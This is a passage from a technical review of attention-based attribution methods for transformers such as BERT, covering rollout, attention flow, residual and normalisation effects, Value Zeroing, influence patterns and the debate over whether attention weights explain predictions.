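Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. A standard maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest amount that can pass between a position in the top layer and an input word.

In the example, the first word can send the second top position at most 0.2 through the first middle position, because the upper pipe has a capacity of 0.2. It can send 0.25 through the second middle position, where the lower pipe is the limit. The maximum flow is therefore 0.45. For the second word it is 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. (In deeper networks, paths overlap and one can't simply add them up.)

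The two flows sum to 1.4 because the algorithm calculates each word's maximum separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. They are therefore upper limits, not shares of a total. For the first top position, flow gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as rollout.

Attention flow is also much slower than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computing time for d layers and n tokens grows as d·n² for rollout and as d²·n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, the second expression is almost 200,000 times the first.

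### Tests against word removal and gradients

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder with 8 heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", for example, the correct answer is singular. The encoder was right 96% of the time. On 2,000 sentences, they compared the [CLS] row of each method with two measures of a word's importance, blank-out (their word-removal test) and the gradient with respect to the word. The table shows the average rank correlations.

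| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 3 | Gradient, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the top layer, rollout and flow predict the effect of blanking out a word much better than that layer's standard weights. But the standard weights of layer 1 do nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.69, although they involve no chaining. The test therefore shows that the top layer's weights alone are a poor guide to the input words, but not that chaining the weights of six layers is much better than using those of the first.

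The low values for rollout and flow in layer 1 are odd. With only one layer, the methods have nothing to chain, so they differ from standard attention only in halving every weight and adding 0.5 to the weight of [CLS] on itself. Halving doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the rank of [CLS] alone. One token can have this much influence in a short sentence. With 15 tokens, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers a perfect rank correlation by 0.375. A comparison that left out [CLS] would be more informative.

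The good results also didn't carry over to a model closer to BERT. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences after fine-tuning it on the film-review task SST-2. The correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for standard attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They describe all three correlations as very low.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the tests because they use no benchmark that defines relevance independently of the network and compare the new methods only with standard attention. The missing benchmark matters less for questions about information flow. Human judgements of which words are relevant would show whether an explanation looks sensible, while removing words shows what the network depends on. The lack of comparisons with other methods is the bigger gap, which Modarressi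 and colleagues later partly filled.

### The fixed half and the missing value vectors

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for sentiment (SST-2), entailment (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They applied rollout to layer matrices built from either attention weights or weighted lengths, which also take the value vectors into account, and varied how much they allowed for the residual connection. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting [CLS] row and a gradient-based score, the gradient of the correct class multiplied by the input vector.

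| Matrix for each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no residual connection | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted lengths, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

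Abnar and Zuidema's original method uses the attention weights and fixes the residual connection's share at half. Its correlation is close to zero or negative on all three tasks. Including the value vectors raises the correlation by 0.35 to 0.72. Measuring the residual connection's share, which is usually far more than half, also improves the correlation on every task.

The same study provides better evidence for chaining than Abnar and Zuidema's. On SST-2, the weighted lengths of layer 12 alone, with the residual vector included, correlate at 0.41 with the gradient score. Chaining all 12 layers raises the correlation to 0.73. Without the residual connection, chaining raises it only from 0.40 to 0.44. Chaining therefore seems to work if each layer's matrix fairly describes what the layer does. However, the gradient score is itself an attribution method, so high agreement doesn't guarantee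 that either method predicts what happens when a word is removed.

Attention weights can mislead badly once they are chained across layers, as BERT's attention to [SEP] shows. Suppose every position gives half its attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10, in line with Clark and colleagues' averages. Rollout halves the attention weights to account for the residual connection, so each layer would take a quarter of a position's content from [SEP]. After five layers, 0.75⁵, or 24%, of an ordinary position's content would have avoided the [SEP] positions. Rollout would therefore attribute about three quarters of the content to paths through [SEP], even though the value vectors there are mostly very short.

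#### Averaging the heads

Abnar and Zuidema average the heads because later parts of the layer combine their outputs. Following each head separately would wrongly assume that the heads never mix. To study a single head, they multiply its attention map by the rollout of the averaged layers below it.

A plain average gives every head the same importance. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "dog" and adds a vector of length 10, while another puts all its weight on [SEP] and adds a vector of length 0.1. The averaged map gives "dog" and [SEP] 0.5 each, although "dog" supplies 99% of the total length. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up each token's weighted vectors over all heads before measuring the length of the sum.

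Lengths still don't show whether one layer uses what the previous layer added. In the two-token example, half of the 0.4 that the first position receives from the second word passes through attention in layer 2, and the other half passes through the residual connection. If layer 2's value matrices zero out the coordinates that contain the second word's contribution, the attention half is actually zero. Multiplying one number per link can't detect this, whether the numbers are attention weights or lengths.

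Abnar and Zuidema suggest building the same graph from effective attention. This would remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect each head's output. But effective weights can be negative, and a negative number can't be a proportion or a pipe's capacity.

### Splitting rollout by the number of attention steps

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, split rollout into parts according to how often information passes through attention on its way up. For two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

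(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂ A₁

The identity matrix covers the path that uses only residual connections. The sum A₁ + A₂ covers the paths with one attention step, and A₂ A₁ covers the path with two. Liang and colleagues divide each part by its number of paths and call the result order-level attention, so first-order attention is the average of all the layers' maps.

In the two-token example, the first position's weight on the second word is 0 at order zero, 0.4 at order one and 0.8 at order two. Rollout combines them as ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.4, the same result as before.

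Rollout assumes that attention supplies half of each layer's output. The decomposition shows that this choice largely determines whether rollout describes a few attention steps or many. With 12 layers, there are 924 ways to take six attention steps but only 12 ways to take one, and rollout gives paths with at most three steps 7% of the total weight. If attention supplied a fifth of each layer's output, those paths would have 79%.

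Liang and colleagues compared order-level attention across six encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and six decoders. They trained an image classifier on attention maps from four models to recognise which of 1,000 sentences a map came from, then tested it on maps from a model of a different family. With ELECTRA-base as the unseen model, the accuracy was 95.2% for first-order attention, 76.3% for second-order, 58.1% for third-order and 13.6% for rollout. With Qwen2-1.5B, a decoder, accuracy instead rose with order, from 52.6% for first-order attention to 76.5% for third-order. Rollout was again the worst, at 27.9%.

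Different networks distribute their average attention over a sentence in similar ways, and the similarity disappeared when Liang and colleagues perturbed the networks' parameters. But before comparing the networks, they set all unusually large weights in each row to zero and rescaled the rest, so the similarity is mostly in the attention that remains after the attention sinks are removed. In a simpler test, they used a standard measure of image similarity to find a sentence's matching map in another model. This worked for 92% of sentences between BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, but only 52% when they used RoBERTa-base's maps to search BERT-base's.

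They also trained a parser that received only the attention maps. With BERT-base, it attached 81% of words to the right parent using first-order attention, 73% using second-order and 66% using third-order, but only 46% using rollout. The parser recovered less grammar from maps that combined more steps. This shows how much grammar can be decoded from the maps, but not which words affect the network's predictions. Order-level attention also shares two of rollout's weaknesses, since it averages the heads and leaves out the value vectors.

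### One strong path or many weak ones

The number of paths causes further trouble in decoders, where a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) compared rollout and flow with the effect of replacing individual tokens in four decoders of up to 4 billion parameters. On 128 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the average rank correlation was 0.32 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of the text.

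Early tokens score highly because they have more routes to the final position. In a 28-layer decoder, the token just before that position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Abnar and Zuidema had expected this bias in decoders and recommended correcting for it, but Jin and colleagues tested the uncorrected versions.

Their own measure scores a token by its single best path. They give each link a resistance of one divided by its weight, add up the resistances along each path, and choose the path with the smallest total. On the same Wikipedia questions, these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the effect of replacing a token. The measure uses the same averaged heads and fixed half as rollout, so rollout's main problem in these models was that it added up all the paths. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes.

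BERT does not have this imbalance, because every position can draw on every other and all input words therefore have the same number of routes to [CLS]. The poor results of weight-based rollout on fine-tuned BERT must have other causes, and Modarressi and colleagues' comparison points to the value vectors and the residual connection. Jin and colleagues tested only decoders, so it remains open whether a single best path would also predict the effect of replacing a word in BERT.

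## Routes that attention maps leave out

In BERT, only attention carries information from one position to another, so every route from "dog" to [CLS] uses it at least once. But within each layer, the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward block can also change the balance between a position's own information and information from its context, and an attention map shows none of these changes.

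### The residual connection and layer normalisation

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis of weighted lengths to the residual connection and the first layer normalisation. The extension is exact. Before normalisation, the vector y at a position is a sum of terms y_j, one for each token, and the position's old vector belongs to its own term. Normalisation turns this sum into

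LN(y) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y) + β

Here m(y_j) is the mean of the term's coordinates, s(y) is the standard deviation of the coordinates of the whole sum, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The divisor s(y) is the same for every term, so it doesn't affect their relative lengths, but γ can. Suppose the position's own term is (4, −4, 0, 0) and the context term is (0, 0, 4, −4), so the two are equally long. If γ is (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25), the context term becomes a quarter as long as the other, and its share of their combined length falls from 50% to 20%.

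Kobayashi and colleagues call this share the context-mixing ratio. They add up the terms from all other positions and divide the length of that sum by the same length plus the length of the position's own term. The table gives the average ratio on Wikipedia segments for five ways of calculating it.

| Basis of the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
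| Weighted lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, residual connection fixed at half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted lengths, actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by attention weights alone, almost everything at a position comes from other positions. When the residual vector and normalisation are included, that share falls to less than a fifth, so attention rollout, which fixes it at half, sets it far too high. The share also depends on the size of the network, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large.

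Kobayashi and colleagues identify two reasons why the output of attention is short compared with the residual vector. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices together shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and large attention weights often fall on short vectors. Averaging probably contributes too, since the mean of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

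A modest ratio in each layer can still replace most of a position's content over 12 layers. If the ratios were true proportions, 0.812¹², or about 8%, of a position's final vector would be content that had never left the position. Using the fixed half instead gives about 0.03%. The 8% figure is close to the median share of 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found with gradients, but the match may be partly luck, because lengths aren't proportions and the calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

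Positions also differ in how much context they take in. In the middle and deep layers, the mixing ratio is 19% to 30% for mask tokens and 15% to 20% overall, which makes sense because BERT has to fill in a masked word from its context. In BERT-base, common words take in more context than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio. The correlation is stronger in BERT-large, but smaller versions show no such tendency or the opposite one.

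Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) that the ratio counts the whole residual vector as the position's own information, although the vector already contains context from earlier layers. They are right about where the information comes from, but their objection doesn't affect the ratio as a description of what one layer adds.

The added context can be important even when the ratio is low. To fill the gap in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" with "do" instead of "does", BERT only needs the information that "pictures" is plural, which takes up very little of a vector with 768 coordinates.

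### The feed-forward block

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it can't bring in new context. However, its input already mixes information from different positions, and the block can pass on some parts and suppress others.

The feed-forward block's effect is harder to measure than normalisation's because the block applies a nonlinear function g to each of its hidden units, and g of a sum is not the sum of g applied to each term. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients to divide the output among the tokens. This method scales all the inputs up from zero together and credits each with its value times the average slope of g along the way.

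A hidden unit adds up its inputs before it applies g, so the slope is the same for all of them. If s is their sum, the formula turns a token's contribution x_j into

x_j · g(s) / s

For a rectifier, the factor g(s)/s is 1 when s is positive and 0 when it is negative. BERT uses GELU, a smoother function whose factor is about 0.84 at s = 1 and 0.16 at s = −1. The factor changes the balance between tokens across units, though not within any one unit, because some units pass on much more than others.

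In an example with two hidden units that use rectifiers, the position's own word contributes −3 to the first unit and 1 to the second, and "dog" contributes 1 and 2. The first unit's sum is −2, so it outputs 0. The second unit's sum is 3, so it outputs 3, of which 1 comes from the position's own word and 2 from "dog". The own word's contribution was the longer vector before the rectifiers (length 3.2 against 2.2), but "dog" contributes twice as much after them.

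The example also shows a weakness of integrated gradients. The position's own word switched off the first unit, since the sum would have been 1 without it, but the method assigns the word no credit because it only divides up what the unit outputs.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed contribution maps before and after each component and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. In BERT-base, the average change was 0.21 for the feed-forward network and 0.27 for the normalisation after it. The feed-forward network changed the maps most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. A rank correlation over all the cells of a map gives the many tiny contributions as much influence as the few large ones, so these numbers don't show how much the main contributions changed.

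To see what the feed-forward network amplifies, they listed the 50 token pairs whose links it strengthened most in each layer, and one of them sorted the pairs into categories by hand. Many pairs were fragments of the same word or parts of multi-word expressions. How often two tokens occur together explains little of this, since its correlation with the amplification was at most 0.14 in any layer.

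Later steps in the same layer undo much of the change. In most layers, the residual vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and normalisation shrinks the few coordinates in which that output has extreme values. Leaving out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest γ, about eight of the 768, reduces the feed-forward network's average effect on the map from 0.21 to 0.09.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that some of this processing may be redundant. The maps support this only for the tokens' relative contributions. A feed-forward network could leave every token's share of the vector's length unchanged and still change the vector's direction in a way that alters BERT's prediction.

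### BERT's vectors as sums of four terms

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, divide a vector by component instead of by token. Since each sublayer adds its output to the previous vector, the vector e at a position is

e = i + h + f + c

The term i comes from the input vector, h from all the attention sublayers so far, f from all the feed-forward networks, and c from the biases and the means that normalisation subtracts. Each term includes the rescaling by every later normalisation. The share of a term t is (e · t) / ‖e‖², and the four shares sum to one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the same kind of projection for single tokens.

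Mickus and colleagues measured each term's share in BERT-base on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The input term dominates at first but falls to 4.5% by the last layer. Attention averages at most 30% in every layer, while the feed-forward term has at least 40% in most layers. The biases supply up to 23% of the final vector, although they depend little on the particular text.

They also trained simple classifiers on each term of the final vector. The table gives the percentage accuracy on two tasks, averaged over five runs. In the first task, the classifier predicts the original tokens at positions selected as in BERT's pretraining. In the second, it picks the sense of an ambiguous word. Always choosing the most frequent sense would give 57% on this second task.

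| Term | Original token | Word sense |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.1 | 58.1 |
| Attention | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Feed-forward | 53.8 | 64.6 |
| Biases | 9.7 | 57.3 |
| All four | 55.7 | 66.0 |

Of the individual terms, attention works best for word senses and the feed-forward term works best for predicting tokens. The 15.1% for the input term is not very surprising, because a tenth of the selected tokens stay unchanged and about another 6% are the word "the".

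Such a classifier shows what one can decode from a term, not how BERT uses it. BERT's own output layer gets only 1.4% of the tokens right from the feed-forward term alone, but 48.8% once the biases are added back. The term contains information that the output layer can't use without the offset from the biases.

Mickus and colleagues reasonably ask whether studies of attention alone can explain transformers if attention supplies only 30% of the vectors. But as they note, the terms aren't independent, so the 30% doesn't limit how much information arrives through attention. For example, a mask token's input vector doesn't identify the missing word, so any information the feed-forward term carries about that word depends on context that attention brought to the position.

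The feed-forward networks also transform this context nonlinearly. The best linear approximation of each network left 30% to 60% of the variation in its output unexplained.

### Following single paths through BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, trace influence along individual paths and treat the residual connection, which they call a skip connection, as a route alongside the attention heads. To compute a path's influence, they multiply the derivatives of each node with respect to the one before it, then average the product over inputs between a neutral baseline (the mask token's vector) and the actual input. Adding up the influence of all paths from a word gives its total influence on the output.

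Even a short sentence has more than 10¹¹ such paths, so Lu and colleagues search for a good one step by step:

1. Choose an output to explain, such as the score for "is" minus the score for "are" at a mask token.
2. Start with all the paths from one input word to this output.
3. In the first layer, choose the position through which the most influence passes, and keep only the paths through it. Repeat this for each higher layer.
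4. Between each pair of successive positions, choose the head or skip connection that carries the most influence.

An influence pattern is the sequence of nodes that the search selects. The search doesn't always find the strongest path. If two paths with influences of 0.25 each pass through one position and a single path with 0.4 passes through another, step 3 chooses the first position and misses the strongest path.

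Lu and colleagues tested a BERT with 6 layers of 8 heads on subject-verb agreement, using four kinds of sentence, and on reflexive pronouns such as "herself", using two. They used 1,000 sentences of each kind. They also analysed 220 short film-review sentences with a fine-tuned BERT-base. In one sentence type, "the farmer that the ... [MASK]", the subject's influence stays at the subject's position through skip connections until the last layer, where head 5 carries it to the mask token.

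On average, 75.4% of the selected links between layers are skip connections and the rest are attention heads. A path through six layers therefore includes about one and a half attention steps on average. Reaching another position takes at least one such step, so information on these paths mostly stays in place and moves once or twice.

The 75.4% is a share of links, not of influence. The selected paths carry only 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the grammatical tasks and 1% in the film reviews. Step 4 also favours skip connections because it compares a skip connection with each head separately. If the skip connection carries 0.3 and each of the eight heads carries 0.1, the search selects the skip connection even though the heads together carry 0.8.

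To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept only the vectors at the selected positions in each layer and set all others to zero. They did the same with patterns that follow the largest products of attention weights, and with patterns based on conductance, a gradient-based measure of how much passes through a single unit. All patterns kept the same number of vectors. The table shows the percentage accuracy.

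| Task | Influence patterns | Attention weights | Conductance | Intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after an object relative clause | 96 | 61 | 93 | 96 |
| Verb after a subject relative clause | 99 | 55 | 91 | 100 |
| Verb in an embedded sentence | 100 | 49 | 88 | 100 |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 96 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Number of a reflexive pronoun | 98 | 56 | 71 | 83 |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | 99 | 65 | 95 | 73 |
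| Film reviews | 97 | 47 | 94 | 92 |

With attention-based patterns, the network performs little better than chance. But the comparison is uneven, because attention weights don't depend on the correct answer, whereas the search for influence patterns uses that answer to keep only the words that support it. This is probably why the network reduced to influence patterns scores higher than the intact one on reflexive pronouns, by 26 points for gender. The comparison with conductance is fairer, and the gap is much smaller.

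When Lu and colleagues also removed all the heads and skip connections outside the patterns, accuracy fell to between 56% and 89%. When they replaced each selected skip connection with all the heads at the same point, accuracy was between 48% and 58%, about the level of guessing. This is better evidence than the 75.4% figure that skip connections matter, because the heads couldn't replace them.

Attention weights still contain some information about the paths. In the grammatical tasks, when a path passes through a head, that head has the largest weight on the link among the eight heads in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

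### Measures for the whole layer

Several measures extend contribution maps to more of the layer. GlobEnc starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' map of the attention block, adds the second layer normalisation, and combines the layers with rollout. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations in a BERT layer counteract each other. A measure that includes only the first can therefore attribute to the layer an effect that the second removes.

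ALTI, the measure in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scores each token's contribution by its distance from the attention block's output rather than by its length. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates, and a smaller distance gives the token a larger share. In the earlier example, where three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the distances are 4, 4 and 0, so the third token ranks first instead of last. ALTI also combines the layers with rollout and, like GlobEnc, leaves out the feed-forward network.

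Rollout reduces each link to a single number. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) instead keep a separate vector for each input word and carry these vectors up through the network. They convert the vectors into each word's effect on the prediction only at the end. They report that DecompX consistently predicts the network's behaviour better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods.

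### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues take a more direct approach with Value Zeroing, which removes a token's contribution and runs the rest of the layer as usual. For one layer and a token j, it works as follows:

1. Run the layer normally and save the output vector at every position.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in all heads, leaving the queries, keys and attention weights as they are.
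3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.
4. For each position i, compute the cosine distance between the new output and the saved one. This is the score for how much i depends on j.

Repeating this for every token gives a complete map. A text of 20 tokens takes 20 extra runs of each layer.

In a hypothetical example, the mask token in "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums" has the residual vector (1, 0), to which "museums" adds (0, 1) and "Jeffrey" adds (0.1, 0). If the layer does nothing else, the output is (1.1, 1). Removing the contribution of "museums" gives (1.1, 0), at a cosine distance of 0.26 from the original output. Removing that of "Jeffrey" gives (1, 1), at a distance of only 0.001.

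Deleting the whole vector of "museums" from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights of every other token. Zeroing only the value vector avoids this, but the score then leaves out a token's effect on where other positions attend.

Because Value Zeroing runs the actual feed-forward network, it needs no rule for dividing a nonlinear output among tokens. But like any method that removes one thing at a time, it can miss redundant information. If two words supply the same information, removing either one alone may change very little. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applies both Value Zeroing and weighted lengths to speech models.

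### Tests with known cue words

Mohebbi and colleagues tested these measures on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct answer, such as "museums", which requires "these" rather than "this". They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, and used half of them for testing. BERT-base chose the right word in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have used the cue words.

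In every layer, attention weights gave the cue word a smaller share of the mask token's score than random scores did. Weighted lengths did much better, but adding the residual connection and the first normalisation to them made the cue word seem unimportant again. Value Zeroing gave the cue word a larger share than the other measures of mixing did across all layers.

The scores for the extended lengths drop because Mohebbi and colleagues normalised the scores in each sentence to sum to one, and the residual vector counts towards the mask token's own score. If that score takes 75% of the total, all the other words together can have at most 25%. Value Zeroing leaves the residual vector in place and gives it no score, so it compares what different tokens add but doesn't show how much of its own earlier representation the position keeps.

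The table gives rank correlations from two further tests, with the pretrained network before the slash and the fine-tuned one after it. The first test uses probes trained to read singular or plural from the mask token's vector, and compares their success in each layer with the cue word's score there. The second test chains the layers with rollout and compares each word's final score with the effect of blanking out that word.

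| Measure | Agreement with probes | Agreement with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weighted lengths | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Lengths with residual connection | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| Lengths with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
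| Gradient times input | −0.96 / −0.99 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| DeepLift (a related method) | −0.97 / −1.00 | 0.20 / 0.29 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

In the first test, Mohebbi and colleagues used GlobEnc and ALTI without rollout. The gradient methods didn't use rollout in the second test, because a gradient at the input already covers all the layers.

Value Zeroing comes first in both tests, though its lead in the second is small. Its correlations with the effect of blanking out words are also low in absolute terms, perhaps partly because of the task. In one example, blanking out the cue word lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.99, so the other words can hardly matter, and their ranking is mostly noise. The test also suits Value Zeroing, since both procedures remove a word and measure a change.

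The correlations with the probes compare only a dozen or so layers, so 0.65 is not a precise estimate. The gradient at a given layer measures how much the prediction still depends on the vector at the cue word's position. Once attention has copied the number to the mask token, this dependence falls and the probes improve, so the two should correlate negatively. Mohebbi and colleagues instead conclude from the strongly negative values that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers.

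GlobEnc scored near zero in the test by Mohebbi and colleagues, but Modarressi and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.7 for closely related measures. Modarressi and colleagues compared the measures with a gradient score for the [CLS] vector in fine-tuned classifiers, whereas Mohebbi and colleagues removed words and looked at a mask token. The ranking of these measures therefore depends on the task and on the reference they are compared with.

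### Separating attention from the rest of the layer

*LIG* (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients; Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) splits each layer of BERT-base into two steps and applies integrated gradients to both. The attention step goes from the tokens' vectors to each head's output, before the output projection. The second step goes from the heads' outputs to the layer's final vector. Suzuki and colleagues call this the MLP step, but it also includes the output projection, the residual connection and both normalisations.

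Integrated gradients need a single number to explain, so they use the distance between the actual output vector and the output for a baseline input. For each position, they scale the contributions to sum to one. Token i's contribution to position j is then

Σ_h (share of token i in head h at position j) × (share of head h in the layer's output at position j)

If "dog" has a share of 0.6 in one head and 0.1 in another, and those heads have shares of 0.25 and 0.75 in the output, "dog" contributes 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.225 to the output.

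As a consistency test, Suzuki and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the whole layer at once and measured the distance between the two lists of contributions. They averaged it over all layers and positions in 1,700 newspaper sentences. The result depended on the baseline for the whole layer:

- When every token's vector started as a copy of position j's own vector, the best two-step version had a distance of 0.214.
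- When every vector started at zero, the best distance was 0.769.
- When they used the first baseline but added an estimate of position j's own share, it was 0.784.

A distance of 0.214 corresponds to moving about 15 percentage points from one token to another. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across baselines, because the baseline also sets the scale. Within each group, the choice of baseline for the attention step mattered much more than the choice for the MLP step, which changed the distance by about 0.001 at most.

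The residual connection probably accounts for much of the gap between the groups. With the first baseline, position j's own vector doesn't change along the way, so its contribution is zero by definition, both for the whole layer and in the best two-step version. The other two baselines assign it some credit, but the MLP step keeps the residual vector fixed, so the two-step version can credit only routes through the heads. The good agreement therefore covers only what other tokens contribute, and the test doesn't show that the method can divide credit between the heads and the residual connection.

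Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the contributions for one sentence about a firm's falling revenue. The contributions came mostly from nearby tokens in the first layers, then from related phrases further away around layer 4, and were spread widely in layers 9 to 11. They call this a qualitative example and haven't quantified the pattern. They also note that the method takes a lot of computation and that they tested it only on BERT-base with one set of sentences. They add that they have no theoretical justification for a unique way of estimating a token's own share, and that the straight line from baseline to input may pass through vectors unlike any the network normally processes.

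### Decoder models

The routes outside attention also matter in decoders, though not always in the same layers as in encoders. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2023 analysis found that GPT-2's feed-forward networks change the contribution map most in the early layers. Their average effect is smaller than in BERT-base (0.15 against 0.21), while normalisation has a larger effect (0.38 against 0.27).

Some recent tracing work uses features instead of positions as its basic unit. Features are interpretable components that a separately trained network extracts from a model's vectors. Circuit-Tracer, a 2025 software library, traces connections between features, so, as Suzuki and colleagues note, it analyses them instead of the original vectors. Such a trace doesn't rely on the assumption that a position still stands for its word, but it depends on how well the features describe the vectors they replace.

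## What happens when attention is changed or removed

Attention weights can describe how information moves without explaining a prediction. Suppose a head at [CLS] gives a weight of 0.9 to "film" and 0.1 to "awful", and their value vectors are (5, 0) and (0, 5). The head adds (4.5, 0.5) to [CLS], most of it from "film". If the classifier uses only the second coordinate, the prediction depends entirely on "awful", and the larger weight is on a word that doesn't affect it.

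Evidence about one claim therefore needn't apply to the other. Naim and Asher, for example, argue that attention must have an explanatory role because a transformer without it would do no better than its feed-forward networks. This is a good argument that BERT needs attention to move information, but it doesn't show that the dark cells in a heat map mark the words that led to a particular prediction.

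"Explanation" also has two meanings in this debate. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to people, and a *faithful* one reflects how the network reached its prediction.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. The vector at each position can therefore contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included film reviews, news topics, diagnoses from hospital records and question answering.

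One test kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one word had a large weight. For one negative film review, which the network had scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the median change was 0.006.

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial ones highlight "was". The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. They suspect that a few words carry most of the evidence in these patients' records,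 so moving attention away from those words changes the prediction.

Jain and Wallace required only that their alternative weights give a similar prediction, so these weights can change the vector that attention passes on, whereas those in the algebraic proof leave it unchanged. The results are evidence that attention weights don't provide a unique explanation, but the weights may still describe what information their layer moves.

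Another test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Across all datasets, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

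Part of this contrast follows from the experimental design. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In the simpler network, a word can reach the output only through its own position, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. In a BiLSTM, the word can also reach the output through its neighbours' positions. If this token mixing means that a position no longer represents only its own word, low correlations would be expected even if the weights described the attention layer perfectly.

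### Deleting weights in order of size

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer itself, whatever words those vectors represent. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The texts were reviews and questions with five or ten possible classes.

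Removing the position with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the predicted class mostly stayed the same. In recurrent networks that attend to whole sentences, which typically number ten or fewer per text, neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90% of cases.

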